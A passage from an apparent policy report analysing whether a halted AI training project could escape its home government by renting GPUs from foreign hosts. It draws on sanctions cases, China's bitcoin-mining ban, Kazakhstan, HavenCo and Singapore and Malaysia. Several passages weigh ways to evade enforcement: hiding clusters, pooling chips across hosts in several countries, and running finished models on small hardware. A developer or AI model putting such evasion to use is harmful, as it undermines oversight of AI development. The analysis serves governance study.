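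The act requires a threat from abroad. The president could probably describe a project already running in a foreign data center as such a threat, though the project might argue that the danger came from America. The project might also invoke the act's exception for "informational materials", which judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked Donald Trump's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether that exception covers model weights. The exception would help the host less, because the host's business is renting out machines.

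Limits on what Americans may do abroad could take away a project's staff, although those who had already chosen to flee would be the least likely to obey. In October 2022 BIS barred "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. BIS has applied related limits to AI. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes guidance on Americans who support the training of models for companies from arms-embargoed countries. But the underlying statute mostly ties such limits to weapons and to foreign military or intelligence services, so stopping Americans from working on a private Western project might take an act of Congress.

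Action against a parent company depends on where the parent is. A US court can order an American parent to make its foreign subsidiary stop serving a customer, and can fine the parent for each day it fails to comply. A foreign parent with American assets faces similar orders and fines, though a court may take longer to establish its authority. If the parent is a shell in the Cayman Islands with no property in the United States, sanctions would probably be quicker than a lawsuit.

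A stock listing gives the government limited direct control over a host. Yandex, the Russian predecessor of Nebius, had a Dutch parent company and shares listed on Nasdaq. After Nasdaq halted trading, Yandex warned that holders of $1.25 billion in notes could demand their money back if the halt lasted more than five trading days. It had to restructure that debt, but its data centers kept running, and trading resumed only in October 2024. A trading halt therefore works best against a host that owes money or needs to raise more.

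Other home states have fewer of these tools. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments. A British minister can impose sanctions alone, but neither Britain nor the EU has as much control over chips or international payments as the United States. If the EU halted a project and the United States disapproved of the order, European law could still bind the developer's European company and staff, but the order might have little effect on a host in Asia.

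### BitRiver as a test of sanctions

The closest test of sanctions on a private host is the case of BitRiver, which ran large halls in Siberia where customers from several countries paid it to power and maintain their cryptocurrency mining machines. In 2021 it moved its legal ownership to a Swiss holding company. On April 20, 2022, eight weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the US Treasury sanctioned the holding company and ten Russian subsidiaries. The Treasury argued that Russian miners were vulnerable because they relied on imported machines and on payments in ordinary money.

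Western customers left almost at once. Compass Mining, an American company that placed its clients' machines with hosts, ended its dealings with BitRiver and tried to sell about $30 million worth of equipment still in Siberia. The Japanese financial group SBI also stopped mining in Russia that year, although falling cryptocurrency prices were another reason.

BitRiver turned to Russian customers, kept building, and remained one of the country's largest mining hosts for years. Russian press reports in early 2026 described insolvency proceedings against its parent company, but a domestic creditor had brought them, almost four years after the sanctions designation. Sanctions may have weakened the company, but their effect is difficult to separate from the effects of the mining market and Russia's own limits on mining.

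This result counts against the dependence view. Washington used one of its strongest financial powers against BitRiver, which lost foreign customers but kept its machines running. But BitRiver had advantages that few hosts would share. Russian banks could replace Western ones, Russian customers could use the available capacity, and the Russian government did not want to help Washington. Mining machines also come mainly from Chinese manufacturers and need little support.

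The Treasury was also trying to reduce Russia's income, and shrinking BitRiver served that purpose. A government trying to stop a training run would gain nothing from scaring off the host's other customers if the fleeing project stayed. Driving them away might even make things worse, because a host that has already lost its Western business risks less by keeping the project and has more chips free for it.

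### Three hosts compared

Suppose the United States has halted an American project, which now wants to rent 4,000 H100s abroad for six months. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| | US-listed | In an allied country | Private, in a non-allied country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable company | Bitdeer, with a Nasdaq listing and a Malaysian data center | Nscale, a British company with sites in Iceland and Norway | An invented firm with local owners, a local bank and second-hand chips |
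| Main ties to the US | Investors, Texas sites, chips | Nvidia as investor, banks, chips | Chips |
| Likely first step | A warning to the company's lawyers | A request to the ally's government | Sanctions |
| Time until the project loses its machines | Days to weeks | Days to weeks if the ally helps, perhaps months if not | Uncertain, and perhaps never |

The US-listed host would be the easiest to stop. Its managers have to tell investors about important business, and this customer would be hard to hide. At double the August 2026 market rate, the project's fees would be more than three times what Bitdeer's whole AI cloud would earn in six months at its second-quarter pace. For one short contract, the company would also be risking its American sites and its ability to raise money. A warning would probably be enough to stop it, even though neither the listing nor the November rule explicitly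 forbids the rental.

If the host is in an allied country, much depends on whether the ally agrees with the halt order. If Britain agreed, it could act under its own law, and the host would have no reason to dispute the reach of American rules. If Britain disagreed, the host could be caught between two governments, as Dresser's French subsidiary was, since a British law of 1980 lets ministers forbid companies to obey certain foreign trade measures. Washington could still threaten the host's chip supply and dollar payments, and a host that wanted to keep growing would probably give way before the two governments settled the dispute.

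The private host in a non-allied country has the least to fear. Washington could sanction it within weeks, perhaps before a nine-week training run finished. The host would then have trouble receiving dollars or buying parts, and its owner might not be able to travel safely to countries that extradite to the United States. But if the project had paid in advance through a local bank, the host could keep paying for staff and electricity in local currency. Keeping the chips running might break American law, but only the local police could enforce that law there.

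## Whether a private host can operate without the host government's consent

The host government controls the local police, so a private host with little to fear from Washington still has to worry about the host government. That government can take any of at least four attitudes, and it can switch between them without announcing it.

| Attitude | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
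| Active protection | Takes a share in the host, guarantees its power or rejects foreign requests | Ethiopia, whose state investment company wants stakes in new bitcoin mines |
| Quiet tolerance | Knows about the host and leaves it alone | Malaysia, while its data centers rented chips to Chinese developers |
| Ignorance | Doesn't know that the host exists, or what its machines are doing | Probably some of China's hidden bitcoin mines |
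| Opposition | Cuts the power, seizes machines or arrests managers | China in 2021 |

A private host without the government's active protection depends on the government either tolerating it or not knowing about it. The government is unlikely to stay unaware of a whole data center, but it may know all about the building without knowing who rents the machines inside.

### What officials can see of a large cluster

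A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 MW with its cooling, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. No grid company supplies that much power without a contract, and in many countries with cheap electricity the state owns the grid company. The cooling equipment has to release nearly all of that energy outdoors as heat. Customs officers record the servers when they arrive, the local authority issues the building permits, and a telecoms company supplies the fibre. Different officials may each know one of these facts, but a minister could collect them all with a few phone calls.

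A converted cryptocurrency mine attracts less attention because most of the work that would draw notice was done years ago. Its new cooling equipment also needs little explanation, since miners all over the world are rebuilding for AI.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, found that the six largest cloud companies offered GPUs in only 30 countries in October 2023. The count left out smaller clouds and is now three years old. Still, officials in a country with only two or three GPU halls know where to look first when they receive a foreign request.

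One interviewed expert guessed that smuggled GPUs in China were going into private clusters, where they could "fly under the radar", because a public cloud that used them would risk its dealings with Nvidia. This guess is about hiding chips from a foreign government, and Chinese officials may have known about the clusters all along.

### China's mining ban as a test

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the best available test of what happens to a large computing industry when its host government opposes it. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China had 75.53% of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019, when Cambridge University began keeping records. That share had fallen considerably before the ban. In June 2021 the network's hashrate, the combined computing power of all bitcoin miners, dropped by 38%. Rauchs points out that this roughly equals China's share just before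 the ban, so nearly all Chinese miners seem to have shut down at about the same time.

The table combines his figures with those in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). For 2026, it also uses estimates by the mining-services company Luxor from Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. Luxor uses a different method, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

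| Share of world bitcoin mining | End of April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 38%, judging by the June fall | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The American and Kazakh gains look like a mass migration, but about half of each is arithmetic. If 38% of the network had vanished and nobody had moved a single machine, the US share would have risen to

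16.8% ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 27%

and Kazakhstan's to about 13%. The remaining eight points for the United States and five for Kazakhstan came from machines that miners switched on in those countries. Some had come from China and others straight from the factory, and the Cambridge data can't separate the two.

The industry as a whole recovered quickly. Hashrate hit its low on June 27 at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses a second. By December 21 it had risen to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. Private companies in several countries housed the displaced miners within about six months, without any government arranging it.

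### How much stayed in China

Mining also came back inside China, or never entirely stopped. The Cambridge figures show no mining there in July and August 2021, then 22.3% of the world total in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. It thinks many had kept working in China and routed their connections through other countries, then became less careful about hiding as time passed. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that Alexander Neumueller, who led the project, acknowledged that nobody knew how many had unplugged that summer. If the Centre is right, some of the machines credited to other countries in August were in China, and fewer had left than the figures suggested.

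The weakness in Cambridge's figures is how it locates miners. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' work and share out the rewards. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools report which countries their members' internet addresses appear to be in. Those pools cover only 32% to 38% of the network, and most of them used to be headquartered in China. A miner can disguise its location with a relay server abroad, which is probably why Germany and Ireland have large shares on the map, although Cambridge knows of no significant mining in either. The centre considers the distortion moderate in normal times, because a detour slows the connection and costs the miner money, but not during sudden shocks such as the ban. Its figures are therefore least reliable for the months around the ban, which matter most here.

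The June collapse is much more certain, because analysts estimate total hashrate from how fast the network produces new blocks of transactions, and a false address doesn't affect that. A great many machines shut down. Their owners then moved some abroad and evidently restarted others after the first inspections.

Five years later, mining in China is still large despite an outright ban and a powerful police force. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025. According to TheEnergyMag, it is common knowledge in the industry that mining never completely left. Philpot attributes the decline since late 2025 to enforcement in Xinjiang, in the far west, but still estimates about 115 EH/s for mid-2026. If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, as fairly modern ones do, they draw between 2.3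 and 3.5 GW, several times the AI capacity that Core Scientific bills for.

The survival of underground mining is the strongest evidence in the mining record for the refuge view, though it is weaker than the total amount of such mining suggests. Cambridge attributes this survival largely to small, scattered sites and to electricity that doesn't come from the public grid. The large, registered mines closed or left. Some local officials probably also know about the hidden mines and let them run in return for electricity sales or a bribe. In that case the mines survive because lower levels of government tolerate them, and the capital's opposition matters less than it seems to.

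### What happened when electricity ran short

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power, a long border with China and no objection to miners, but it soon ran short of electricity. Its hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021, which at the efficiency of the time probably meant more than a gigawatt of new demand on an ageing grid. Repeated power failures followed before the end of the year. In January 2022 the government shut down the internet for about a week during violent protests, and miners had to stop. It then raised taxes on miners and began searching for unregistered ones. The national grid company also cut off registered miners who had paid their bills.

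The welcome lasted about half a year. In that time, a cluster like Naver's, with 4,000 recent chips, could finish a GPT-4-sized training run with months to spare. CoreWeave's largest cluster, however, would get only about halfway through a run the size of Grok 4's.

Kazakhstan's government kept up the pressure on miners for years. Philpot lists electricity rationing, a requirement that miners sell coins through the state-sponsored financial centre in Astana, and further action against illegal sites. Kazakhstan's hashrate was about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, little more than half its 2021 peak, while the world total had grown about fivefold since early 2022. The government has recently changed direction again, with a decree that offers miners tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

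A fleeing project would not cause a shortage like this, because its 4,000 H100s would use 5 or 6 MW, perhaps half a percent of what the Kazakh miners were using. But it could easily lose power in a shortage that others caused, since a grid company that has to save a gigawatt disconnects whole classes of customers regardless of what each one computes.

Other governments have been gentler with the miners they already had:

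- Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in the middle of 2025. Existing mines kept running, and hashrate there was still 35% higher in mid-2026 than a year before, though below its peak.
- Norway also turned against new mining sites in 2025, and its hashrate has stayed level.
- Paraguay, which has surplus power from the Itaipú dam, gained 26% in a year.

A host that already has its power contract therefore seems fairly safe from a change of policy, at least where electricity is plentiful. A developer arriving later may find every new site closed, which is another reason for a fleeing project to prefer an existing host.

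Venezuela's government reaffirmed a complete ban on mining in May 2026, yet the country's hashrate rose by a fifth that quarter, to about 6 EH/s. Philpot's explanation is that the state runs most of the mines itself, on power the national grid can't use, and enforces the ban against private miners. A private host in such a country has to fear that the government will compete with it. It might also fear that the government will seize its machines, which are worth far more if they can train AI models.

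### Why a training cluster is easier to close than a mine

Because mining machines work independently, a miner can put five of them in a barn and five more in the next valley. If the police find one group, the other can keep mining. The chips in a training run are usually in one place, so the police can stop the whole run there.

The difference has little to do with how much power a site uses. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, relays a CoinShares report on the US miner Marathon, which has put mining machines into containers at sites of roughly 10 MW with intermittent power. 4,000 H100s would need less power than one of those sites has, but they are worth so much more per megawatt than mining machines that the owner would be unlikely to leave them in a container in a field.

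Frances adds that miners can put up with interruptions that AI work can't. Luxor's chief operating officer makes a similar point in Philpot's article: a mine can shut down in an instant when the grid is short, and AI sites can't yet do the same. For training, this is somewhat overstated, because the main cost of a blackout is time. If the power failed for eight hours every day, a nine-week training run would take at least

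9 × 24 ÷ 16 = 13.5 weeks.

A host state that disliked a project but wanted to avoid an open dispute could slow it considerably just by putting the building first on the list for power cuts.

A raid would also do less lasting damage to a training run than to a mine. The police would seize the machines, but the project may have a recent copy of the model in another country and could continue from there if it found a second host. If five hosts in five countries pooled their chips as described earlier, the home state would have to persuade five governments. Running a finished model takes even less hardware. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kW with cooling, which is not unusual for a small business, so a government that opposed the project might never find them. The miners who stayed in China are a fair comparison for a host that only runs finished models.

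### Whether lax rules bring in data centers

A government might tolerate a doubtful host because it hopes to attract an industry. If strict rules in one country sent data centres to its neighbours, the neighbours would have a motive to stay lax. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, looked for this effect with a different kind of rule, limits on sending personal data abroad.

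The researchers used a commercial property database to count new data centers in 195 countries from 2010 to 2024. A language model graded each country's data law on a seven-step scale, and the researchers checked a large sample of the grades by hand. They studied what happened after a country first adopted a law at least as strict as the European Union's, which 63 countries did. They compared these countries with others that had not yet tightened their laws or never did, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

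On average, a country that tightened its law gained 0.83 extra data centers a year, but the standard error was 1.25, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1.6 to a gain of about 3.3. In countries with above-median economies, the gain was 1.2 a year, which was statistically significant and about 40% more than before. This was probably because companies had to process more of their customers' data inside the country. In smaller economies there was no measurable effect.

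Kässi and Lehdonvirta also added up new data centers in the other countries of the same region and found no change after one country tightened its law. A government therefore has little reason to think that lax rules alone will attract data centers from neighboring countries. However, the test can't detect moves to another continent, and a fleeing project would readily move that far. The database also misses many small private operators, the kind of company most likely to host such a project.

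A more basic difference is that the laws require companies to keep some computing at home, while a halt order forbids the work there altogether.

Cryptocurrency sites showed no response to the data laws, which don't affect miners because they hold no personal data. The researchers included these sites only to check that the method wasn't picking up a general building boom, so the result doesn't mean that miners ignore regulation. The events of 2021 show that miners respond strongly to a law aimed at them.

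### HavenCo, a data haven at sea

One company, HavenCo, tried to operate without a host state. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the east coast of England that its occupants, the Bates family, call an independent country. HavenCo's founders, the programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, offered to store data beyond the reach of any government's courts. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts the company's history.

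Britain extended its territorial waters from three to twelve miles in 1987 and has said ever since that Sealand's platform falls under its jurisdiction. It has never tried to enforce this, and has quietly tolerated Sealand for decades, presumably because Sealand has never done much harm. The United States was less tolerant of an unlicensed radio ship that flew Sealand's flag off Long Island in 1988. The government obtained and served a court order within three days of the first broadcast.

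HavenCo's business plan projected yearly revenue of up to $65 million by the third year, but the company ended up with about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. Its fibre link to England came late, and HavenCo went offline for two months when the firm that ran the link went bankrupt. The satellite link it used instead was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Britain didn't have to act, although the fibre ran to its shore and the supply boats left from its harbours. The founders knew how exposed they were and planned, if everything else failed, to accept British law and carry on as an ordinary British data center.

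HavenCo's worst trouble was with the Bates family. Its plan had named only one risk from Sealand, a breach of contract, and called it unlikely. But the company owed the family large payments that it couldn't afford, and the family's adviser began to interfere in technical decisions and worry about Sealand's reputation. The dispute reached a crisis in May 2002 over a customer who wanted to stream films from DVDs. By 2003 Lackey had left, and he told a conference that HavenCo was nearly defunct. Grimmelmann concludes in *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) that its founders took law itself "a bit too much for granted".

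A tiny company from the dot-com years is weak evidence about modern GPU hosts, but the contract problems would be much the same today. A fleeing project that pays six months' rent in advance to a host in a country with unreliable courts can't easily sue if the host takes the money and calls the police. It may not be able to sue in a country with good courts either, because it would have to tell a judge what the machines were for.

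### Singapore and Malaysia under pressure

Singapore and Malaysia welcomed data centers and asked few questions about who used them, but both later took action against companies suspected of diverting chips. Singapore's police acted in the Aperia and Megaspeed cases. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country.

American pressure was an obvious reason. Singapore and Malaysia both need Nvidia's chips for an industry they have spent years building, and in early 2025 the US government was openly considering limits on sales to the region. Each government also had its own reasons. Singapore's prosecutors brought fraud charges, which protect the country's reputation as a place to do business, and Malaysia did not want to become known as a smuggling route.

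Neither government stopped hosts from renting chips to Chinese developers, which was legal there and brought in money. They acted against false statements and against chips that might leave the country. A fleeing project that told its host the truth and kept the chips where they were would give them neither reason to act. The home state would have to ask them to close a legal business because of what a customer was computing, which neither has done so far.

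The two governments might still agree to close a host. Washington's new license requirement covers both countries despite their earlier cooperation, so they have a strong motive to win its goodwill, and closing one host with a notorious customer would be an easy way to do that. A government could also resent the treatment and do nothing. Singapore has a reputation to protect and seems more likely to help than a country that has already lost access to American chips and has little left to bargain for.

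### How long tolerance would have to last

China's big registered mines closed within weeks of the mining ban, as expected if private hosts need the government's consent. Many Kazakh miners stopped within months of the first power shortages. Suppliers had not cut off either group. Consent should matter even more for AI, because a training cluster can't be split among many small sites as a mining operation can.

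But consent in this sense requires little of a government. Kazakhstan never promised the miners anything, and they still had about six months there. A project that needs nine weeks could finish while the government was still undecided. This supports the refuge view for short projects, and the survival of mining in China supports it for anyone who only wants to run a finished model. Singapore and Malaysia give some support to the dependence view, because demand for American chips gave Washington influence over the governments as well as the hosts.

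None of these governments faced a foreign request to switch off a particular training run that was legal on its soil. When one does, the most useful fact will be how many days it takes to cut the power after the request. If a friendly government typically acts within a week or two, a private host is no refuge for training once the home state has found it. If the request takes three months to pass through the ministries, a GPT-4-sized run on 4,000 recent chips would be over by then.
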